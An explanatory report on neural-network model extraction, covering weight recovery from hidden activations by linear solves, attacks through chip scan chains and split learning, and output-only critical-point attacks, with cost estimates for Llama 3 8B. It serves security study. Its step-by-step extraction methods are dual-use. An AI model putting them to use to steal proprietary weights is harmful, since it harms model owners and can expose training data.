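# Recovering a neural network from its activations, outputs and physical traces, and what encryption and obfuscation protect

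## Weights, activations and the ways an attacker can see them

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network does well on example data. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) lists three major expenses in this process: collecting the data, training many trial versions to find good settings, and the final training run. Anyone who obtains the finished weights avoids these costs. Owners also have a security reason to keep weights secret, since someone with a spam filter's weights can work out which messages will get past it, and someone with a model's weights can sometimes extract private training data.

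In model extraction, also called model stealing, someone recovers a network that its owner meant them only to use. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to a 1991 paper by Baum. Whether an attack works or a defence helps depends mostly on what the attacker can see and what kind of copy they would accept.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

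A network computes in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before and does this to it:

x_i = activation(W_i x_(i−1) + b_i)

Here x_(i−1) is the incoming list of numbers (for the first layer, the input itself). W_i is a table of weights with one row per neuron, and b_i lists each neuron's bias, a constant added to its sum. This report counts biases as weights. The sum inside the brackets gives each neuron's pre-activation. The activation function is applied to each pre-activation separately to give the layer's activations, x_i. A common activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The architecture is everything about this layout except the weights: the number, type, size and order of the layers, and their activation functions.

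Take a network with two inputs, u and v, and two ReLU neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(2u − v + 0.5)
- h2 = ReLU(u + 3v − 1)
- output = 3h1 − 2h2

For the input (1, 1), the pre-activations are 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the output is 3 × 1.5 − 2 × 3 = −1.5. For the input (1, −1), the pre-activations are 3.5 and −3. ReLU turns the −3 into 0, and the output is 10.5. Someone observing the second neuron's activation on that input sees a zero and learns only that its pre-activation was not positive.

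### Many sets of weights, one function

Swapping the two neurons, along with their outgoing weights 3 and −2, doesn't change what the network computes. Neither does doubling the first neuron's incoming weights and bias, to (4, −2) and 1, and halving its outgoing weight from 3 to 1.5. On the input (1, 1) that neuron now gives 3 instead of 1.5, but the output layer multiplies it by 1.5 instead of 3, so the output is still −1.5. This rescaling works for every input and every positive factor, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

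An attacker who sees only outputs cannot tell these versions apart, however many inputs they try. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) therefore dismiss exact recovery from outputs as a goal, because it is impossible in principle for ReLU networks. They add a third source of ambiguity, dead neurons, whose activations never contribute to the output, so an owner could insert or delete them without anyone outside noticing.

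The symmetries usually hide very little from an attacker. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a whole region of weight settings for which reordering and rescaling are the only ambiguity. The number of independent quantities in the function is therefore the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons, since one scale is lost per neuron. Reordering does not lower the count, because there are only finitely many orders. The example has nine weights, counting an output bias of zero, and two hidden neurons, so outputs can fix seven quantities. The theorem does not cover every setting of the weights. Grillo and Montúfar also constructed networks from which no neuron can be removed without changing the function, but whose weights can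 still vary continuously in further ways that leave it unchanged.

Rescaling a neuron's weights leaves the network's output unchanged only for ReLU and closely related activation functions. For tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, the output stays the same if you flip the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) recounts this result from work in the 1990s.

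Hidden activations remove the ambiguity. The original and the doubled network both output −1.5, but the first neuron gives 1.5 in the original and 3 in the doubled network. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proved that, for some activation functions, seeing every layer's activations is enough to determine the weights.

### What the attacker wants

To recover the exact weights, an attacker must find the numbers the owner stored, in their original order and scale. An equivalent network may have different weights but gives the same output on every input, so it is just as good for an attacker who only wants to run the model.

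A surrogate only has to do the original model's task about as well. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish copies that give correct answers from copies that give the same answers as the original, including its mistakes. They call the second quality fidelity. It matters to someone who plans to attack the original, because an input that fools a faithful copy is more likely to fool the original too.

A surrogate can agree with the original network on most test data and still be far from equivalent to it. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a network on its answers (a form of distillation), using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They gave the copies advantages including the original's starting weights and its order of training examples. The copies chose the same label as the original for 93.7% of the test pictures, but for only 65.7% of random-noise inputs.

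Equivalence is also hard to check. For any finite set of probes, meaning inputs that the attacker knows or chooses, Sarangi and colleagues construct two different ReLU networks, each with three hidden neurons, that agree on every probe. The construction uses a function that is zero everywhere except for a narrow bump between two probes. Jagielski and colleagues show that checking equivalence is NP-hard even with both sets of weights, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in all cases. Carlini and colleagues therefore use a graded definition, in which two networks are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent if their outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs. The strength of a paper's claim to have a "functionally equivalent" copy depends on the values of ε and δ.

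Some attackers get, or want, only the architecture. Stealing it can be a first step towards stealing the weights, because the attacks by Carlini and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues both assume that the attacker already knows the architecture.

### What the attacker can see

Suppose the example network is a yes/no classifier that answers "yes" when its output is above zero. The table shows how much an attacker learns from the input (1, 1) under different kinds of access.

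| Access | What the attacker gets | Who might have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label | "no" | a user of a service that returns only its verdict |
| Score | "no", with probability 0.82 | a user of a service that also reports confidence |
| Logits | −1.5 | a user who receives the raw output |
| Hidden activations | 1.5 and 3 | the operator of a machine that runs some of the layers |
| Physical measurement | a recording of power use, radio emission or timing that varies with the numbers in the chip | anyone holding the device |
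| The file | all the weights, unless the owner encrypted them | anyone who copies the storage |
| Running memory | the weights in use, plus the input and the activations | an administrator of the server, or an intruder with the same rights |

Logits are the raw scores before the model converts them to probabilities. Chen and colleagues rank raw output as the most revealing answer and the bare label as the least. When there are many possible labels, a service can also return something in between, such as only the five most likely labels and their probabilities. A full list of probabilities contains slightly less information than the logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

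Physical measurements are side channels, meaning they come from the computation itself rather than from the model's outputs. They matter most when the owner ships the model inside a product. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) gives smart cameras, drones and autonomous vehicles as examples. No interface on these devices exposes the weights, but the customer can put a probe on the circuit board.

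Papers use the term "white-box" differently. Jagielski and colleagues use it for an attacker who has the weights, while the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses it for one who can exploit gradients (the rates at which outputs change with inputs or weights) or hidden activations.

Whether an attack would work on a deployed model depends partly on which numbers the attacker needs to read. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) recovered close copies of blocks taken from the language models Qwen, Llama and Gemma. They fed inputs directly into a single block and read its outputs. A customer of a chat service can do neither, and Shi and Fu say that working out a block's responses from the full model's output remains an unsolved problem.

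### The user's input is a different secret

Activations depend on both the input and the weights, so they can reveal either. Suppose an observer knows the example's weights and sees the activations 1.5 and 3. Then the input (u, v) satisfies 2u − v = 1 and u + 3v = 4, so it must be (1, 1). An observer who knows the inputs but not the weights has the same kind of equation, with the weights as the unknowns.

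A language model's activations can expose its user's text. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reconstructed text from the last-layer activations of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and concluded that those activations are as sensitive as the text itself. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, cite work showing that different inputs produce different hidden activations, which makes recovery possible in principle, but say that no existing method reliably recovers the input from the output text or the logits alone. A scheme that protects the user's text from the company running the model may do nothing to protect the company's weights from the user, and vice versa.

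### Limited precision

Computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, commonly 64, 32, 16 or 8. Fewer bits mean fewer possible values, and an 8-bit weight can take at most 256. The longer formats are usually floating-point, which means they store a sign, a power of two and a fraction with a fixed number of binary digits. Qaiss and colleagues point out that in 16-bit half precision, the nearest available number to 0.1 is 0.0999755859375. The gaps between available numbers widen as the numbers grow, from about 0.001 just above 1 to about 0.008 just above 8. Rounding during the calculation makes it harder for an attacker to recover the weights. Suppose a neuron's running sum is 8 in half precision, and the next weight times its input should add 0.002. The sum stays at 8. It would also stay at 8 if the weight were 50% larger, so the attacker can't distinguish the two candidate weights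 using that input. Qaiss and colleagues found that such collisions accumulate over long sums and can make it infeasible to identify the correct weight.

Numerical precision also matters for attacks on outputs. Carlini and colleagues assume that the target computes in 64 bits, and they refine each recovered layer because errors in one layer cause further errors in the next. On six Qwen layers computed in high precision, Shi and Fu's copies had median relative errors below one part in 100,000. In their four experiments with 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, the median error was between 0.3% and 4.6%. Those experiments produced working copies of the block, but none matched every stored weight.

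But coarse storage can also help the attacker. The true weight has to be one of the available values, so a close enough estimate can be rounded to exactly that value. *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes an attack that used power measurements to do this for a weight set to 1.43, which 32-bit storage turns into roughly 1.4299999. The first estimate was 33 steps off, and a final search recovered every bit of the stored number. This was a single weight in a first layer, where there are no errors from earlier layers to interfere.

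### Encryption, obfuscation and reverse engineering

Encryption transforms data so that it is useless without a key. It should remain secure even if the attacker knows everything about the method except the key. A thief who copies an encrypted version of the example network gets random-looking bytes that cannot be run. But an ordinary processor cannot run the network either until someone decrypts it, and the decrypted weights then sit in memory. Trusted execution environments, which are isolated parts of a processor, are designed to protect them there.

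Obfuscation makes the contents of a program or model hard to read but leaves it runnable, so anyone who holds a copy can run it on any input without a key. Carlini and colleagues' attack needs only a model's answers to queries, so they put obfuscated models that a company has released to the public in the same class as online prediction services. Ciphers are designed to keep an attacker from recovering the key by choosing inputs and studying outputs, but neural networks aren't trained to protect their weights in this way.

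The symmetries above can be used as a crude obfuscator. Shuffling the neurons in each layer and rescaling each by a random positive factor makes the stored numbers look nothing like the originals. But a thief doesn't need the originals, because the scrambled network is equivalent and runs just as well.

"Reverse engineering" has two meanings in this field. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), it means recovering the weights of an unknown network up to reordering and rescaling. In mechanistic interpretability, it means working out what a network's internal numbers do, and researchers use hidden activations for this too. Success at one does not bring success at the other. Someone who has copied the two-neuron network has every number in it but may not know whether it predicts house prices or filters spam, while interpretability researchers mostly start with models whose weights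 they already have.

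## Solving for the weights when hidden activations are visible

An attacker who can see a layer's inputs and outputs can often work out its weights with ordinary algebra. The attacker undoes the activation function to recover each neuron's pre-activation z, then solves Wx + b = z for W and b. These equations are linear because each pre-activation is a sum of weights times known inputs, plus a bias, whereas a deep network's final output depends on its weights in a more complicated way.

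Take the two-neuron network again, and suppose an attacker can choose inputs and read every activation.

| Probe (u, v) | h1 | h2 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0) | 2.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 5 | −10 |

The top three rows determine the first neuron's weights and bias. All three readings are positive, so the ReLU passed them through unchanged. The input (0, 0) gives the bias, 0.5. Moving to (1, 0) adds the weight on u, which is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, and then moving to (1, 1) adds the weight on v, which is 1.5 − 2.5 = −1.

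Those rows don't determine the second neuron's weights and bias. Its reading is zero on (0, 0) and (1, 0), and each zero gives only the inequality that the pre-activation was not positive. The weights (0, 3) with bias 0 fit all three readings, as do the true weights (1, 3) with bias −1. The attacker needs three inputs on which this neuron fires, such as (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 2). Going from (0, 1) to (1, 1) raises the reading by 1, which is the weight on u. Going from (0, 1) to (0, 2) raises it by 3, which is the weight on v. The reading at (0, 1) is 2, so the bias is 2 − 3 = −1.

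The output layer takes h1 and h2 as its inputs, so the top three rows also give its weights, 3 and −2, and its bias, zero. The attacker used five probes in total, but (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2) would have been enough, because both neurons happen to fire on all three.

Each neuron in a layer with n inputs has n + 1 unknowns (n weights and a bias). Let the columns of a matrix X be the layer's inputs for N probes, each with a 1 appended for the bias, and let the columns of Z be the corresponding pre-activations. Then Z = BX, where B holds the weights and biases. There is exactly one solution for B if the n + 1 rows of X are linearly independent, which requires at least n + 1 probes. With more probes, the attacker can use least squares, which finds the B that minimizes the total squared difference between BX and Z and so averages out small errors in the readings.

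### How many probes are enough

Sarangi and colleagues proved conditions under which this procedure recovers the weights exactly. The activation function must be analytic (smooth enough to equal its own power series near every point), non-polynomial and injective, meaning that no two pre-activations give the same activation. Tanh and sigmoid qualify. If the number of probes exceeds the width of the widest layer, counting the input, then for almost every choice of probes the hidden activations determine the weights of almost every such network. Here "almost every" means that the exceptions form a set of lower dimension than the space of all weight settings, so weights drawn at random from a continuous range have probability zero of being an exception.

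The proof also gives the algorithm, which solves for one layer at a time. Most of the proof shows that the rows of X stay independent from layer to layer. The number of probes can't be lowered in general. For a tanh network with one hidden layer of m neurons, Sarangi and colleagues show that m probes almost never suffice, because the output neuron has m + 1 unknowns and the probes give only m equations.

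From outputs alone, the bound is much larger. A family of analytic networks with q weights needs at most 2q + 1 probes, and for one family of sine networks, 2q − 2 are not always enough. For a tanh network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output, q is 33. An attacker who sees this network's hidden activations needs at most five probes, compared with 67 from outputs alone. The output-only theorem is also weaker because it determines only which function the network computes, not which weights it has, and gives no method for finding them.

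Existing methods for recovering weights from outputs alone are much less direct. *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Two Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Fornasier, Klock and Rauchensteiner, 2019) estimates second derivatives of the output, extracts from them a set of vectors from both layers, and then uses a partly heuristic rule to assign each vector to a layer. When hidden activations are visible, we already know which layer and neuron each equation belongs to.

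ReLU is neither analytic nor injective, so none of these guarantees apply to it. The pair of ReLU networks built around a narrow bump shows that outputs cannot always identify a network exactly. Hidden activations would distinguish that pair on any probe to the right of the bump, where all three neurons fire with different values. They would not help if every probe lay to the left, because all three neurons would be zero in both networks. A finite set of probes can always miss the region where some neuron fires.

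For ReLU networks, Sarangi and colleagues therefore prove an approximate guarantee. The attacker draws probes at random from an input distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, any network in the family that matches all the hidden activations on those probes will differ from the target, in any neuron, on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the same distribution. The number of probes needed grows roughly as q log q. If the attacker sees only outputs, the bound has an extra factor equal to the number of layers. The bounds are loose for small networks. With ε and δ both at 1%, the formulas give about 57,000 random probes for the two-neuron network when hidden activations are visible and about 125,000 when they are not, although five chosen probes were enough in the example above.

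They also ran reconstruction experiments, though only on tiny networks. They trained one copy of the 33-weight tanh network on its final outputs and another, layer by layer, on its hidden activations. The training probes lay between −1 and 1, and the test inputs between −3 and 3. The layer-by-layer copy became essentially exact once it had enough probes, while the output-only copy improved slowly and kept a much larger error. The gap was wider for a ReLU network with two hidden layers of four neurons that computed a deliberately jagged "sawtooth" function. Training on outputs failed to reconstruct it at all, while training on hidden activations reconstructed it almost exactly. Both copies started from random weights and learned by ordinary regression, so the failure may reflect the difficulty of that training more than a lack of information in the outputs.

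### Attention layers

Modern language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a list of numbers. They mix ordinary layers with attention layers, in which each token's new value is a weighted average of transformed versions of all the tokens. The averaging weights come from comparing tokens with one another. In the notation of Sarangi and colleagues, a layer with a single attention head (one such averaging unit) computes

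softmax(P M Pᵀ) P W

where the rows of P are the tokens, M sets how strongly each token attends to each other token, W transforms the tokens, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

This isn't linear in M, but the attacker can recover the two matrices separately. If the input is a single token, its averaging weight is 1, so M drops out and the output is the token times W. If each token has d numbers, d such probes reveal W. With W known, one more probe containing d + 1 tokens reveals the averaging weights, for a total of d + 1 probes. The ratio of two averaging weights is the exponential of the difference between their scores, so taking logarithms gives the entries of M.

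For a stack of attention layers with up to h heads each, Sarangi and colleagues prove that d(2h + 1) + 1 probes are enough if the attacker sees every layer's output. In an experiment with two layers, two heads and d = 4, the formula gives 21, but nine probes were enough, compared with about 31 when the attacker saw only the final output. At d = 4,096 with 32 heads, the scale of a small modern language model, the formula gives 266,241.

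The theorem establishes what each layer computes but not the stored weights, because models store M and W as products of smaller matrices, and many different factors have the same product. The stacks in the theorem also omit a real transformer's feed-forward layers and normalisation, the residual connections that add a layer's input to its output, and the mask that stops a language model from using later tokens. The probes are arbitrary lists of numbers, but someone typing text into a model can supply only the lists that correspond to actual tokens.

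### The cost for an 8-billion-parameter model

Meta's Llama 3 8B, whose weights are public, gives a sense of the scale. Each of its 32 blocks has a feed-forward part with three matrices. The "up" matrix turns each token's 4,096 numbers into 14,336 without adding biases, and it holds 58.7 million weights.

Each row of this matrix has 4,096 unknowns, and each token supplies one equation per row, so the attacker needs at least 4,096 tokens whose inputs to the matrix are linearly independent. For each token, the attacker must record 4,096 input numbers and 14,336 output numbers. At two bytes per number, the minimum recording is 151 megabytes, about 29% larger than the 117-megabyte matrix.

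An attacker would want extra equations to average out errors. With ten times as many tokens, the recording grows to 1.5 gigabytes, and least squares takes about 7 trillion additions and multiplications, or several seconds on a machine that performs a trillion per second. The "down" matrix, which turns the 14,336 numbers back into 4,096, needs at least 14,336 tokens. Since the same text passes through every layer, one recording of that length, perhaps 10,000 words of English, could in principle be enough for all the feed-forward matrices in the model. An attacker who can read the right numbers accurately would therefore have little trouble gathering enough data or doing the computation.

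### What breaks the linear solve

Spare equations greatly reduce the error that rounding causes. Llama 3 uses a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. Suppose that the inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, a typical weight is about 0.02, and the processor sums accurately before rounding the result. The rounding error in each recorded output is then typically about 0.002. With exactly 4,096 tokens, the error in each recovered weight would also be about 0.002, a tenth of a typical weight. With 40,960 tokens, it would fall to about 0.00001. The numbers that bfloat16 can represent near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so the attacker can recover a stored weight of that size exactly by rounding the estimate to the nearest one. Near 0.001 they are only about 0.000008 apart, so smaller weights would be approximately right but not exact.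 These estimates assume accurate summing, and the collisions that Qaiss and colleagues found in half-precision sums would make recovery harder.

Real inputs don't vary independently, though, and this is a more serious problem. Suppose an attacker on the first neuron of the example gets readings only for the inputs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), where u and v are nearly equal. The true readings are 0.5, 1.5 and 1.49, which give the correct weights, 2 and −1. An error of 0.005 in the last reading, making it 1.485, changes the weights to 2.5 and −1.5. Their sum is still right because the inputs varied widely in the direction where u and v rise together, but their difference changes from 3 to 4 because the inputs hardly varied in that direction. A copy with these weights works on inputs like the ones recorded but is wrong on inputs where u and v differ more.

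In some networks, the inputs to a layer never vary in a certain direction. For example, layer normalisation, a step used in GPT-2, subtracts the average from each token's list of numbers before the next layer uses it. One combination of the inputs is therefore always constant, and the attacker can't separate its contribution from the bias. The recovered weights may differ from the stored ones, but the network still computes the same function because it never produces an input for which the difference matters.

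Neurons that seldom fire require more data. If a ReLU neuron with 4,096 inputs fires on one token in a thousand, the attacker needs about 4 million tokens to collect 4,096 equations. If it never fires in the recording, its incoming weights stay unknown, and the copy will behave correctly until some input activates the neuron. Smooth activation functions such as SiLU, which Llama uses, cause a milder version of the problem. As z decreases from zero, SiLU(z), which is z times the sigmoid of z, dips slightly below zero and then rises back toward it, so a negative reading has two possible pre-activations. A positive reading has only one, so the attacker can use only the positive readings to solve for the weights.

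Llama's feed-forward blocks are also gated, meaning that each neuron multiplies SiLU(g·x) by u·x, where g and u are separate rows of weights. The calculation for the "up" matrix assumed that the attacker could read u·x before this multiplication. If only the product is visible, the equations are no longer linear in the unknown weights. An attacker who can feed in both x and −x can get a much simpler expression by adding the two readings. Because SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z, the sum is (g·x)(u·x), from which the attacker can recover the weights. Someone who only records traffic can't use this method because they don't choose the inputs.

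The hardest case is when the attacker sees only the summed output of a whole block. In Llama 3 8B, the attacker must then fit the 176 million weights of a feed-forward part together, without seeing any individual neuron, and the ambiguities of order and scale return. Shi and Fu had this kind of access, could also choose the inputs, and recovered close copies. For sequences of analytic layers in general, Sarangi and colleagues prove that an attacker who sees the output of every layer needs at most q + w + 1 probes, where w is the number of weights in the largest layer. If each block counts as one layer, that is between 8 and 9 billion probes for a model the size of Llama 3 8B, compared with about 16 billion when the attacker sees only the final output. Both figures are upper bounds, and the proof doesn't show how to find the weights. In practice, the attacker would have to train a copy of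 each block on its recorded inputs and outputs, which is easier than training a copy of the whole model but isn't guaranteed to reach the right weights.

### Reading activations through a chip's test port

Someone who can read hidden activations can usually also read the weights, because both sit in the same memory while the model runs. An intruder who controls the server would copy the weight file. The linear solve is useful only where something protects the weights but not the activations.

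Test circuitry on chips is one such case. A scan chain links a chip's internal registers (small stores that hold intermediate results) in a line, so that a tester can stop the chip and shift the contents out one bit at a time. *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (2022) describes the usual way to access the chain, a five-pin connection called JTAG. One pin switches the chip into test mode, and the register values come out on another. Researchers had already used scan chains to attack the ciphers DES and AES.

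Jiang, Potluri and Ho (2023), in *Scalable Scan-Chain-Based Extraction of Neural Network Models*, applied the method to neural networks. They assumed an attacker who works at an outside chip assembly and testing company, knows the network's architecture, and can run the network on chosen inputs. The scan chain doesn't reach the private storage that holds the weights, but it does reach the registers that the activations pass through. A 2021 attack had made one neuron respond at a time, then changed the input slightly to find the weights one by one. Jiang and colleagues instead fed in random inputs, recorded every layer's activations, inverted the sigmoid activation function and solved for all the weights by least squares. The number of probes they used was one more than the width of the widest layer, the same number as in the theorem Sarangi and colleagues published three years later.

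They tested 14 networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels. For five of these networks, the table gives the width of each layer and the accuracy of the original and its copies.

| Layer widths | Original | 2021 attack | Least squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 784-32-10 | 96.41% | 96.41% (51,530 probes) | 96.41% (785 probes) |
| 784-2048-10 | 97.9% | 97.9% (3,297,290 probes) | 97.9% (2,049 probes) |
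| 784-512-64-10 | 97.06% | 95.93% (936,890 probes) | 96.1% (785 probes) |
| 784-256-64-32-10 | 97.21% | 10.32% (471,882 probes) | 97.21% (785 probes) |
| 784-256-128-64-32-10 | 97.3% | 11.35% (561,354 probes) | 97.3% (785 probes) |

The accuracy of the 2021 attack's copies fell to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten digits, whenever its solver failed on an entire layer, which happened mostly in deeper networks. The least-squares copies matched the original's accuracy in 12 of the 14 cases. Jiang and colleagues tested some copies with fewer probes, and most of these still reached roughly 90% accuracy with about 550 probes, too few to determine the weights.

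The recovered network sometimes matched the original's accuracy but not its weights. In the 784-256-64-32-10 network, each neuron in the third layer has 65 unknowns, and 785 random inputs produced only 46 independent equations for them. Many neurons in the layer before had saturated: their pre-activations were so large or so negative that the sigmoid returned almost exactly 1 or 0. Jiang and colleagues chose the solution with the smallest weights. For one neuron in a third layer, they report that most errors over 10,000 test images were below one in a billion. The copy is an excellent substitute for the original in digit recognition, but 19 combinations of each third-layer neuron's weights remain undetermined, so the two networks could behave differently on inputs unlike the random ones.

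All of this was simulated with 64-bit numbers, and saturation would be worse on most real devices. In 64 bits, the sigmoid of 40 rounds to exactly 1, so the 40 can't be recovered. In 16-bit half precision, the sigmoid rounds to 1 for inputs of about 8.3 or more. Manufacturers can also leave the scan chain unconnected when they package a chip, although that may not stop an attacker at the packaging company.

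### Models split between two parties

In split learning, a client runs the first layers of a network and a server runs the rest, so the client never has to share its raw data. As *NoPeek* (2020) describes, the client sends the activations from its last layer to the server during training, and the server sends back gradients, which the client uses to adjust its own layers. Each side can try to recover the weights that only the other side has.

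In split learning, the server sees the activations leaving the client's layers but not the inputs that produced them, so it can't solve a linear equation for the weights. If the client's part is a single fully connected layer, the activations alone can't determine the weights, because doubling the inputs and halving the weights gives the same activations. More generally, the activations stay the same if the inputs are multiplied by any invertible matrix and the weights by its inverse. The server therefore has to guess the inputs and weights together. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes attacks that alternate between adjusting the guessed inputs and adjusting a copy of the client's layers until the two fit the activations.

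*UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) showed that a server that follows the protocol and knows only the architecture of the client's part can recover the inputs and obtain a surrogate "functionally similar" to the client's model, without the client noticing. The survey also covers an attack in which the server doesn't know the architecture and trains a surrogate for the client's layers.

The client has a different advantage, since it knows exactly what it sends. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (2023) studies a client that tries to copy the server's layers using the gradients it receives. If the server held only a linear layer with one output, one gradient would reveal every weight except the bias, because the rate at which the output changes with each input is the weight on that input.

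Even one ReLU layer complicates this. Suppose the server holds the two-neuron example and returns the gradient of its output. At (1, 1), where both neurons fire, the gradient is 3 × (2, −1) − 2 × (1, 3) = (4, −9). At (1, −1), where the second neuron is off, it is (6, −3). Up to sign, the difference is (2, 6), which is the second neuron's incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight. The sign stays unknown because the client can't tell from gradients alone which of the two inputs switched the neuron on. To settle it, the client would need the server's predictions, which the protocol doesn't provide. For deeper server models, *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* uses training instead of algebra. All five of its attacks train a randomly initialised copy of the server's layers, some of them on inputs that the client crafted using the gradients, and these too produce surrogates.

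The linear solve would work in full if one party could see the inputs and outputs of each layer. Software that records activations for debugging, monitoring or interpretability research can expose both. A company might keep its weights under strict control but store these recordings on an ordinary file server, or let outside researchers request hidden activations from a private model. If the recordings include the inputs and outputs of individual matrices, a few tens of thousands of tokens could be enough to rebuild those matrices, so the company would need to guard the recordings as closely as the weights. If the recordings cover only the boundaries between blocks, a thief would still have to do the nonlinear fit. Activations that a protected processor sends to an unprotected one for faster calculation are exposed in the same way, unless the protected processor disguises them first.

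## Recovering a network from its outputs alone

An attacker who sees only the outputs of a ReLU network can recover its weights by finding where the output's slope changes. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network is a linear function plus a constant, so its slope stays the same. When a neuron switches, the slope changes by an amount that depends on that neuron's weights. Carlini and colleagues used this fact to build a general attack in 2020. They borrowed the idea from differential cryptanalysis, in which a codebreaker feeds a cipher pairs of slightly different inputs and studies how the outputs differ.

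Their attack requires a known architecture and 64-bit arithmetic. The attacker must also be able to submit any list of numbers as an input and receive the raw output. Later researchers have removed the need for the known architecture and the raw output, but so far only on small networks.

### The attack step by step

The attacker begins by searching along a line for critical points, the inputs at which some neuron's pre-activation is zero. In the two-neuron network, the output along the line of inputs (t, 0) is 0 up to t = −0.25, then 6t + 1.5 up to t = 1, and 4t + 3.5 after that. The attacker doesn't know these formulas but can measure the slope anywhere by querying two nearby inputs.

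The slope is 0 at t = −1 and 4 at t = 2, so there must be at least one bend between them. If there were only one, it would lie where the straight lines with those slopes through the two points meet, at t = −0.875. But the slope is 0 on both sides of −0.875, so there must be more than one bend. The attacker splits the interval at t = 0.5, where the slope is 6, and repeats the test on each half. The line at t = −1 meets the line at t = 0.5 at t = −0.25, and the line at t = 0.5 meets the line at t = 2 at t = 1. The slope changes at both t = −0.25 and t = 1, so both are critical points.

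Next, the attacker measures the slope in every input direction on each side of a bend. At (−0.25, 0), the gradient jumps from (0, 0) to (6, −3). This jump is the first neuron's incoming weights, (2, −1), multiplied by its outgoing weight, 3. The attacker can't separate the two factors, so the jump gives only the ratio of the incoming weights, 2 to −1. That ratio is enough because rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change the function. The bias follows from the location of the bend. If the weights are (2, −1), the pre-activation at (−0.25, 0) is −0.5 plus the bias, so the bias must be 0.5. At (1, 0) the jump is (−2, −6), which gives the second neuron's ratio of 1 to 3 and, for weights (1, 3), a bias of −1. Cryptanalysts call a neuron's weights, when known except for their scale and sign, its signature.

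The sign has to be found separately, because the jump doesn't show on which side of the bend the neuron is active. A neuron with weights (−2, 1), bias −0.5 and outgoing weight 3 would switch at the same inputs and cause the same jump of (6, −3), but it would be active where the real neuron is inactive. A wrong sign changes the function, unlike a wrong positive scale.

Away from the bends, the gradient is a sum of the neurons' weights, c1 × (2, −1) + c2 × (1, 3), in which the coefficient of any inactive neuron is zero. At (−1, 0) the measured gradient is (0, 0), so c1 and c2 are both zero and both neurons are inactive. The formulas 2u − v + 0.5 and u + 3v − 1 are both negative there, so the attacker has the right signs. This method finds all the signs in a layer together, but the attacker must be able to vary the layer's inputs in at least as many independent directions as the layer has neurons,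 which is usually possible only for the first layer.

For deeper layers, an attacker can use the "neuron wiggle". Starting at a critical point, the attacker makes a small change to the input, chosen to change the target neuron's pre-activation as much as possible. The output should change noticeably in the direction that turns the neuron on, while the ReLU blocks the neuron's change in the opposite direction. Other neurons also respond, which makes the comparison less reliable, so the attacker repeats the test at many critical points and takes the majority result.

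Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute its activations for any input and treat them as the inputs to the next layer. In the example, only the output layer is left. Because it is linear, the attacker can solve for its weights, 3 and −2, from the queries already made. In a deeper network, the attacker repeats the procedure on the next hidden layer.

In deeper layers, the attacker can't recover the weights attached to a neuron that is off near the critical point being examined. Suppose a neuron in the second hidden layer has incoming weights (1, 2, 5, 3). At one critical point the third incoming activation is zero, and the attacker recovers (2, 4, ?, 6). At another the fourth is zero, and the attacker recovers (−1, −2, −5, ?). The first two entries, which appear in both readings, have the same ratio, so the attacker attributes both readings to one neuron and merges them into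 (1, 2, 5, 3), up to scale and sign.

### How deep the attack has gone

Carlini and colleagues extracted a digit-recognition network with about 100,000 weights using about 3 million queries and less than an hour of computing. Their method found the neurons' signs by trying combinations, so the work doubled with each extra neuron in a layer. The deepest network they attacked had three hidden layers, of 20, 10 and 10 neurons.

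Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) introduced the two faster sign methods described above in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. Their experiment on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1.2 million weights started from correct signatures and recovered only the signs, as Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep*. When Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) ran both stages together in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-Fidelity Model Extraction*, they got no further than the third hidden layer. On a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, 36 hours of computing recovered six of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer.

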